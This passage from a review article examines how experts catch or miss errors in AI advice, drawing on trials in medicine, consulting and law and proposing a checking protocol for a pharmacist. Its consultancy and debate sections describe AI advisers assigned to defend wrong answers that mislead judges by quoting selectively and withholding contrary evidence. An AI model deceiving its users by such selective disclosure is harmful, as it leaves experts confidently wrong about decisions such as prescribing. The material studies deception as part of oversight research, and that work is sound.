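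Time pressure probably makes checking less likely, but neither the BCG experiment nor the trial in Pakistan varied the time available. Consultants had an hour for one case and physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes. In *Mata*, the plaintiff's lawyers filed the invented texts nearly six weeks after Avianca warned that it could not find the cases, so lack of time does not explain what happened.

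Seniority offers some protection against wrong answers, at least in reading images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists all gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they did so 20, 25 and 46 per cent of the time, respectively. The most senior group resisted bad advice better while using good advice just as much, which suggests they were better at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to follow advice. Even so, wrong suggestions cut their accuracy by nearly half. The radiologists saw a fixed answer. A conversation might help senior experts more, since they know what to ask, or it might persuade them more.

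The BCG consultants who had GPT-4 were mostly early in their careers. Walsh describes them as junior associates and consultants. Partners with decades of experience might have noticed the clues in the interviews more often, but they might also have done less of the kind of spreadsheet work that exposed the problem.

### Right advice that experts reject

Experts also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with medical AI did no better than the AI alone. If the physicians had reliably accepted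 the AI's correct answers and caught its errors, they should have outperformed it.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, possibly because they disregarded some of its right answers. They spent a median of 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 for physicians without it, so they evidently did not just copy its answers. Weak prompts could also explain the lower scores. The Munich study of brain scans provides clearer evidence, because its chat logs show that residents sometimes left out a right diagnosis that the chatbot had mentioned.

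The habit that protects an expert from a poor adviser can do harm when the adviser is good. Suppose an adviser is right 95 times in 100 and a physician rejects one in ten of its right answers. She will reject nine or ten right answers, while the adviser can mislead her at most five times. Whether she should accept its advice more readily depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A pharmacist who rejects sound advice about an antibiotic may lose ten minutes calling the haematologist, while one who accepts bad advice may cause a serious bleed. But when a physician is diagnosing a fast-moving infection, rejecting a correct answer could be the more dangerous error.

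## Questioning an AI consultant assigned to defend one answer

In the BCG experiment, GPT-4 often defended a wrong recommendation, but the researchers did not control which answer it defended. In a set-up called consultancy, they do. Researchers give an adviser, known as the consultant, one of two possible answers to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who knows less about the question than the consultant asks it questions and then chooses an answer. (BCG's consultants were the people taking advice. Here the consultant is the one giving it.)

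In debate, a second adviser defends the rival answer, and each tries to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

### Why researchers assign the answer

When people rate a language model's answers during its training, they may reward answers that only sound true. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, describe consultancy as a worst-case version of that training, because the consultant has to persuade the judge even when its answer is wrong. To study the problem with the people and models then available, they created an artificial gap in knowledge.

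Each question was about a science-fiction story and had a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The advisers could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team, took turns as advisers and judges. The judges were therefore practised at argument but knew nothing about the story. In some sessions GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

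| Advisers | Sessions | Judge chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, in debate | 154 | 84% |
| One person, as consultant | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4, in debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4, as consultant | 76 | 80% |

With human advisers, judges did significantly better in debate than in consultancy. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, and the participants changed over that time.

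### Good liars and bad ones

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40 per cent of the time. If consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, the judges' overall accuracy of 74 per cent implies that they accepted about 88 per cent of the right ones. In signal detection terms, these rates give a discrimination (d′) of about 1.4 and an acceptance tendency (c) of about −0.5, which means the judges could tell right from wrong fairly well but leaned towards believing the consultant.

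The pattern reversed with GPT-4. Judges reached the right answer 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one and 74 per cent of the time when it defended the right one, so they accepted 13 per cent of its wrong answers (d′ of about 1.8 and c of about +0.2). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was bad at lying. A judge could catch it in a clumsy falsehood or get it to produce good arguments for the other side. When it told the truth, judges had no lie to catch, and some remained suspicious.

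That advantage has probably disappeared. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 defended true and false answers with similar fluency, so the 2023 results with human consultants may be a better guide to current models than the results with GPT-4.

Questioning a human consultant was also slow. Consultancies lasted four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but judges learned only 0.01 bits per round, compared with 0.09 in debates. One bit would take a judge from 50 per cent confidence in the right answer to certainty. The scoring system penalised confident mistakes and extra rounds, and judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies. They could have scored −1 by saying "50 per cent" at the start and asking nothing.

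### Taking the judge's questions away

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the experiment with stronger AI advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy picked the most persuasive. The 21 human judges, paid workers screened for careful reasoning, made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60 per cent.

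Khan and colleagues also varied who asked the questions.

| Version | Who questioned the advisers | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | Human judge |
| Interactive debate | Human judge | Human judge |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Human judge |
| Interactive consultancy | Human judge | Human judge |

Accuracy was identical in the two kinds of debate. The researchers found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of consultancy either.

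The debate result is fairly direct evidence that a judge's questions add little when an opponent is already attacking each argument. In the consultancy experiment, people did no better with their own questions than with a model's. Both versions included questions, so the result cannot show whether questioning a single adviser is better than just reading its case. Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversation with hints comes closer to testing this, though their hints gave no reasons.

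### What the judge did not think to ask

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every session in which a judge chose wrongly. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 14 per cent, the judge was simply gullible, going along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. Michael and colleagues had found that judges failed to get key evidence in 52 per cent of the mistakes in their human consultancies, although careful questioning sometimes brought out the right passage.

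The consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that contradicted it, so they seldom needed to invent anything. Judges suspected this selective quoting and asked for contrary evidence, but often got none. A judge who gets none cannot tell whether the story contains no such evidence or the consultant is withholding it.

This could happen to the pharmacist with the warfarin patient. In an invented example, someone has instructed her adviser to defend trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. It cites a study in which patients on warfarin took the drug safely with extra blood tests. The adviser doesn't mention that the study excluded people with poor kidney function, which her patient has. She asks how often patients were tested and how many bled, and it answers both questions accurately. Unless she thinks to ask who was excluded, she could question it for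 an hour and come away more confident. A second adviser defending nitrofurantoin would probably mention the exclusion in its first reply.

A questioner can test only what she thinks to ask about, and the adviser chooses what to reveal, which limits how much she gains from asking more questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person questioning a language model as a form of consultancy. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates are 30 and 10 per cent, a false claim survives one check at most 40 per cent of the time. It would survive three independent checks at most about 6 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). But the checks are not independent if all three questions miss the same sentence that the adviser left out, and the third may then add almost nothing to the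 first.

In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, in which language models served as both questioners and judges, accuracy did rise as consultancies grew from one round to as many as six. Consultants became less persuasive whether they were defending right or wrong answers, but those defending wrong answers must have lost more persuasiveness, since accuracy rose. The model judges were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, whereas in debate, accuracy rose with the advisers' persuasiveness.

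The genuine quotations mattered too. Model judges did worse with only the arguments, and best with only the quotations. Among the human judges who gave feedback, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on the quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify evidence, an adviser could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right.

### Scientific claims and lay judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and questions about the real world. Lay people recruited online chose between two statements on a subject such as nuclear fusion or quantum computing, went through a consultancy or a debate of three rounds, and then chose again. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and then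 decided the idea was not viable.

People in the debate group read a finished transcript without asking questions, while those in the consultancy group almost certainly typed their own. Carro and colleagues describe a judge who poses questions, and they ran the consultancies on a chat platform, but they do not explicitly say that the human judges wrote the questions. If the judges did, people who questioned one adviser gained less than people who read an argument between two.

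The published percentages make it possible to work out how many people changed their minds in each direction.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Gave up a right answer | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Corrected a wrong answer | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57%, then 73% | 58%, then 68% |

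In the consultancy group, 34 of the 80 people changed their answer, but accuracy barely moved because the changes for the better and for the worse cancelled out. If the consultant defended each statement half the time, about 40 people would have started out disagreeing with it, and as many as 85 per cent of them may have switched to its answer. They also ended up much more confident.

Debate did better than consultancy because people kept more of their right answers. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers. This makes sense if hearing a rebuttal gives people who are already right a reason to keep their answer.

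The evidence for debate is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group improved significantly on its starting point, but it began ten points below the other group, and the nine-point gap between them at the end could be due to chance. The debates also contained up to twice as much text, because both set-ups limited each turn to 100 words and a debate had two speakers. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing consultants twice as many words per turn. In addition, domain experts had not checked the statements.

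In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for debate on a subject where people already had firm opinions. They asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy did, and fewer people abandoned a true belief for a false one. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate. The benefits were greatest for people with mainstream views, while debate made sceptics less overconfident.

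Part of debate's advantage may come from the judge hearing both cases, whether or not the advisers answer each other. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on how people supervise AI, reports that the strongest alternative to debate in one experiment was "double consultancy", in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer. A professional could do something similar by asking for the best case for each of two drugs in separate conversations.

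### Advisers that nobody has told what to defend

Unlike the consultant, an ordinary AI adviser is usually right, can change its answer, and has no instruction to hide anything. These differences affect how far the results apply.

Whether questioning an adviser works better than accepting every answer depends on how often the adviser is right. The judges who questioned human consultants accepted about 88 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. On questions with two options, those rates produce the right final answer 74 per cent of the time when the adviser is right half the time, compared with 50 per cent for accepting every answer. If the adviser were right 95 per cent of the time, judges with the same acceptance rates would score about 87 per cent, while accepting every answer would score 95. At these rates, questioning is better only if the adviser is right less than about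 83 per cent of the time. Real users would presumably narrow the gap with a good adviser by coming to trust it more.

Carro and colleagues instructed the consultant not to concede. An ordinary model may back down when a user objects, and it will often supply evidence against its answer if she asks for it. This should make questioning more useful than it is in consultancy, at least when the model has the evidence. If the model lacks the study that contradicts its answer, questioning can't reveal it. The pharmacist would then get the same confident but incomplete reply as she would from a consultant withholding the study.

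An AI adviser's wrong answer may be harder to detect when the adviser believes it than when it has been assigned to defend it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper from Carro's group, found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. The judges who questioned GPT-4 in 2023 could sometimes spot a wrong answer because the model argued for it so poorly. When an ordinary adviser is wrong, it is usually defending the answer it rates as most likely, so its argument may not have this weakness.

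For these reasons, some researchers doubt that consultancy is a good benchmark. *Confirmation bias* cites a critique of versions that assign the consultant a side, and a proposal to instead measure how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. Consultancy is still a reasonable model of an adviser with a stake in the answer, such as a drug company's chatbot set up to recommend the company's own product.

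### Judges who know the subject

The experimenters chose judges, or designed questions, so that the judges would know little about the answer. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 91 per cent of judges began between 45 and 55 per cent confident in either answer. Professionals seldom start out so uncertain. The pharmacist already knows that kidney function matters for many antibiotics, so she is more likely to ask who the study excluded. The most common problem in consultancy was failing to get at the decisive evidence, so expertise should help most there.

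The results only hint that a correct background belief helps people keep their right answers. Carro and colleagues first asked participants a general question about each subject, such as whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. In the consultancy group, those who answered it correctly still later gave up 11 of their 29 right answers to the specific question (38%), and those who answered it wrongly gave up 7 of 12 (58%). The difference is in the expected direction, but the numbers are very small.

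Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges, some of which already knew most of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 84 per cent of the time before questioning a consultant and 77 per cent afterwards. A well-informed judge can lose accuracy by questioning a consultant that is wrong half the time, much as an accurate model can when a user challenges it. Debate did not reliably prevent such losses. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but barely changed that of most other well-informed models. A language model is a poor substitute for a pharmacist, though, since it may defer to an argument because of how it was trained.

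Experts outside the laboratory can also read the source themselves, whereas these judges could not open the story. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who had read it would have chosen the right answer about 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those who questioned a human consultant. The pharmacist can read the study's list of exclusions herself, without having to think of the right question to find it.

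## Procedures and displays that help experts catch errors

Experts can catch what an adviser leaves out by reading the source themselves, but they cannot do that for every answer, so researchers have looked for procedures and displays that prompt closer scrutiny where it is needed. Some are used before the expert sees the advice, some change the answer itself, and the rest are used during or after the conversation. Each takes time or leads people to reject some good advice, so evaluating them means measuring these drawbacks as well as the errors caught.

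### Answering before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is to have the expert write down an answer before reading the adviser's. This makes her work through the case herself, and any disagreement gives her a reason to look closer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested this idea on 199 lay people before chatbots were common. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some versions showed the suggestion at once, while others made participants choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues call these requirements cognitive forcing functions.

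When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants followed it 64 per cent of the time if the suggestion appeared at once and 48 per cent of the time if they faced a hurdle. They found the right ingredient in 8 per cent of these cases with immediate suggestions and 27 per cent with a hurdle, compared with 49 per cent for people working without AI. Accuracy across all meals, however, was almost the same with immediate suggestions (56 per cent) as with hurdles (57 per cent). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that the hurdles lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The effects of the three hurdles did not differ measurably, so answering first may work no better than a 30-second wait.

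In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), specialists rarely gave up a right answer after reading an AI's suggestions. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, completed 556 evaluations of complex cases. One group worked alone. The other listed their diagnoses, read fixed suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5, and could then revise their lists. The first group had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2 per cent of evaluations, and the second group did in 57.5 per cent.

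When a doctor's first list was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected it in 85 of 178 cases. Only one right answer was lost to a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues give this as one in 69, but 69 seems to be the number of all right first answers in the group, including those that GPT-5 agreed with, so wrong suggestions probably put fewer than 69 answers at risk. The two groups took about the same time. The drawback was that doctors passed over a right diagnosis in the other 93 of the 178 cases. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent.

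Doctors in the group with AI got 25.4 per cent of their first answers right, before seeing its suggestions, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors working alone. Those with AI may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, though chance or a different mix of completed cases could also explain the gap. A first answer rushed to unlock the advice is unlikely to help much in catching errors. The trial also had no group that saw the suggestions first, so it cannot show that the order mattered.

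### Who should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders directly. They gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 and the cases that Goh and colleagues had used. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the case into GPT-4 and read its analysis before writing their answers. In the AI-second group, they wrote their answers using ordinary resources, pasted them into GPT-4 with the case, then revised them.

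Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering (the AI-first group) scored 85 per cent, and those who saw it after giving their own answers (the AI-second group) scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-second group had scored 75 per cent before seeing the analysis. The AI-first group was ahead by 8.9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. Answering first took about a minute longer per case (688 seconds compared with 631), though this could also be due to chance. Answering first did not encourage physicians to question the AI either, as a third of the AI-second group typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 11 per cent of the AI-first group.

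These results do not rule out a benefit from answering first. GPT-4 alone scored about 90 per cent, so whichever order made physicians more willing to accept its advice would raise their scores. A less accurate adviser would be a better test of whether answering first protects physicians from its errors.

In the trial's AI-second group, the physician's answers also partly shaped the model's, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 AI-second cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time. In 29 matching AI-first cases, where the model had not seen a physician's answers, the figure was 3 per cent. An expert can avoid this influence by writing her answer elsewhere and giving the model only the facts of the case, though the trial did not test this.

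Another proposal is to show advice only when the expert is unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, recommended this after a study of 227 radiologists. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. It helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain advice did harm. Rajpurkar inferred the rule from those results. It would miss cases in which an expert is confident but wrong.

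### Stated doubt

Another remedy is to include a statement of doubt in the model's answer wherever it is likely to be wrong, so that the user can focus her checking on those parts.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt didn't indicate which ones were wrong.

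Participants who saw AI answers with doubt expressed in the first person answered 72.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9 per cent for those who saw the same answers without the doubt. Doubt expressed impersonally had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Participants who worked without the AI did best, at 74.2 per cent.

Comparing answers with and without doubt within each group shows what changed. The last two columns give the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the published estimates.

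| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, doubt | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no doubt | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, doubt | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Expressions of doubt made people less ready to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the doubt was worded in the first person, people's accuracy fell by 3.0 points when the adviser was right and rose by 8.4 points when it was wrong. At those rates, adding doubt to answers at random raises overall accuracy only if the adviser is wrong more than about 26 per cent of the time.

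An expert with a good adviser therefore needs it to express doubt when its answers are wrong. The coloured warnings on GPT-3's measurements came closer to this because they were based on the model's own probabilities. Kim and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident and that the doubt they express in words is a poor guide to accuracy. Still, random expressions of doubt prompted some checking. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34 per cent of answers with first-person doubt and 23 per cent of those without.

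### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations and sources are meant to give users something to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, tested both on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could write a follow-up question but saw no reply before they had to answer.

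| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Wrote a follow-up to a right answer | Wrote a follow-up to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 12.7% | 25.6% |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mainly made them accept more of both. People also took longer with sources than with a bare answer, by about 11 seconds when the answer was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong.

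Explanations and sources also discouraged follow-up questions. Participants wrote one for only about a quarter of the wrong answers that came with both, compared with two-thirds of those that came with neither. The explanations may have already dealt with some of the questions participants would have asked. But participants accepted wrong answers almost as often with explanations and sources (76.9 per cent) as without them (78.2 per cent), so the fuller answers did not make up for the lost questions. Experts should be wary when a well-referenced reply makes them feel no need to question it.

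Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link to a source, and 45 opened one every time. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. This difference may exist only because more careful participants opened more links. Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were generally accurate.

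Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants accepted 69.7 per cent of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3 per cent of the other explained wrong answers. Contradictions are useful warnings, but most people missed or ignored them even within a single paragraph. A pharmacist would probably notice a dose that did not match the stated weight and kidney function, but the experiment did not include experts.

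### A plain answer, a list or a chain of steps

The format of an explanation matters to experts too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years in medicine, to diagnose 20 cases from text and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. They could not reply to GPT-4.

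Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning steps were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. This was partly because the advice itself was better. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave a plain answer. When it gave a list of diagnoses, the first was right in 65 per cent. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant benefit from showing the steps.

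When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.6 per cent of the time in the plain format, 30.4 per cent with the steps, and 80.0 per cent when it came first in a list. Showing the steps therefore did not help them reject wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were right, they adopted it close to 90 per cent of the time in every format.

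Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so the reader chooses from it and stops thinking of alternatives. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in different formats, which could explain some of the gap. Still, as in the AMIE trial, a list may help readers find possibilities but be a poor way to choose among them.

### Help during a consultation

Some advisers work while the expert is still gathering facts. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one made by Medsys AI, which is among the authors' affiliations. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, the software listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other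 120, the physicians had no diagnostic aids, not even reference works.

Physicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in an estimated 74.6 per cent of consultations with the software and 62.3 per cent without it. Their first choice was right in 57.0 per cent with the software and 47.8 per cent without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the software took about 35 seconds, or 10.7 per cent, longer.

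In the consultations without AI, the software still ran but physicians couldn't see its suggestions, which let the researchers estimate how often physicians would have made the same mistakes unaided. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8 per cent of cases if the suggestion was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. The 17-point gap suggests over-reliance, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of 37.

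The benefit seemed greatest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 44 points, while physicians did 8 points worse with the software in the easiest quarter. But Cusacovich and colleagues ranked difficulty by how often physicians without AI failed, so a case that went badly by chance in that group would count as hard and make the software look helpful. A case that went well by chance would have the opposite effect.

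### Questions to the user, and prompts for the user to try

Zheng and colleagues found that people examine an answer less closely when the adviser first asks about their preferences. They distinguish such questions from ones that ask the user to reason about the answer, and cite an experiment in which reasoning questions helped people spot flawed claims. An adviser might, for example, ask a pharmacist which of the patient's test results would rule out its suggestion, which would give her something specific to check.

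Suspecting an error seems to help little unless the user works out what is wrong. Zheng and colleagues later showed participants the planted mistakes and asked whether they had noticed them. People who said they had identified the mistake had accepted the faulty paragraph 24 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong and 92 per cent for those who said they had noticed nothing. These groupings rely on participants' recollections.

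Another option is to suggest prompts that users can use to challenge an answer. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT-4o, then answered them again after seeing such prompts. These included "I think you are wrong. Try again" and a request to explain why the answer might be wrong. People submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 second attempts and corrected a mistake in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 attempts and fell in eight. The study was small and most of the first answers were right, but it gives little reason to expect a list of stock challenges to help much.

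Experts can challenge an answer more effectively when they have the facts in front of them. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 described a patient as having a fever. One physician compared the reply with the case notes and pointed out that they mentioned no fever, and GPT-4 replied that 99.6°F was indeed below the threshold.

### Checks after the conversation

After the conversation, an expert can give the answer to a separate model and ask it to find mistakes. The second model has no earlier answer of its own to stay consistent with, and it may mention evidence that the first model left out, as an opponent does in a debate.

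The closest test on experts comes from Everett and colleagues, whose system set out the physician's diagnoses beside its own and criticised each one. Physicians using it gained 7 to 10 points over ordinary resources, while those in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues gained only two from plain GPT-4 on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit the new design, but their physicians were also more used to AI. Only 8 per cent had never used it, compared with 32 per cent in the earlier trial. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of the criticism, because the same model produced the diagnoses and the criticism in one conversation, and every physician with AI had access to both.

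A critic can catch most of an adviser's errors and still object to more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose an adviser is right 950 times in 1,000, and a critic objects to 70 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. The critic will object to 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so an expert who abandoned every answer it criticised would mostly be abandoning right ones. She should use its objections to decide what to check. A second model can also miss errors that she would find simply by looking at the source, as other AI tools did in *Noland*.

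Starting a fresh conversation helps in a narrower way, by removing the influence of whatever the expert said earlier. This could matter a good deal, because GPT-4's lists closely followed the physicians' own. If the second answer differs from the first, the expert has reason to investigate, but Tran's results showed that getting the same answer again is only weak reassurance.

A colleague brings separate knowledge and can ask about the patient. It seems sensible to describe the case to her before mentioning the AI adviser's answer, which could sway her too. This advice extends the results on answering first, but the trials described here did not test it on colleagues.

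Feedback on outcomes helps by teaching the expert how far to trust the adviser, as it did for lay people in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A pharmacist could keep a log of the advice she checked and what she found. This would give her feedback sooner than waiting to hear what happened to her patients, provided she sometimes checked answers that looked right.

### A protocol for the warfarin question

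The pharmacist with the warfarin patient could combine several of these remedies in a few minutes. The evidence varies a great deal from step to step, and none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Evidence from experts | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a view and a level of confidence | Specialists rarely lost right answers (Bentegeac and colleagues), but answering first did no better than seeing the AI's answer first (Everett and colleagues) | Lay people followed fewer wrong suggestions (*To Trust or to Think*) |
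| Keep that view out of the first prompt | GPT-4's lists echoed physicians' answers when it had seen them (Everett and colleagues) | Models did worse when a simulated patient slanted the facts |
| Ask what evidence would overturn the answer | None in these trials | Weak: suggested challenges changed 3 of 47 answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) |
| Check one decisive fact outside the chat | Court cases show the harm of skipping it, but no trial here isolates it | People who opened sources caught more wrong answers, though they chose to do so |
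| Decide, and record what the check found | None in these trials | Feedback taught lay people how far to trust an adviser |

Before opening the chat, she writes that she would ask for a different antibiotic because of the interaction with warfarin, and that she is fairly sure. She then gives the AI adviser the patient's age, medicines, allergies and diagnosis, and asks what to prescribe without mentioning her own view. Suppose the adviser recommends nitrofurantoin.

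The adviser agrees with her that the order should change. She is most likely to stop at this point, but instead she asks which fact about the patient would make nitrofurantoin the wrong choice, and where she could confirm it. Rather than just challenging the adviser, she is asking for something she can look up. The adviser replies that the drug is unsuitable if the patient's kidneys work poorly.

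She checks this herself instead of asking the adviser. She finds the limit on the drug's official label and then the latest kidney test in the patient's record, and the result is below the limit. This check would have missed the problem if the adviser had named a trivial fact or left out the important one, so she also relies on her own knowledge of what usually matters for antibiotics.

She now has reason to reject both the original order and the adviser's alternative. She calls the prescriber, explains the two problems, and suggests they choose a third drug with the haematologist. She notes in her log that the adviser recommended nitrofurantoin without asking about kidney function.
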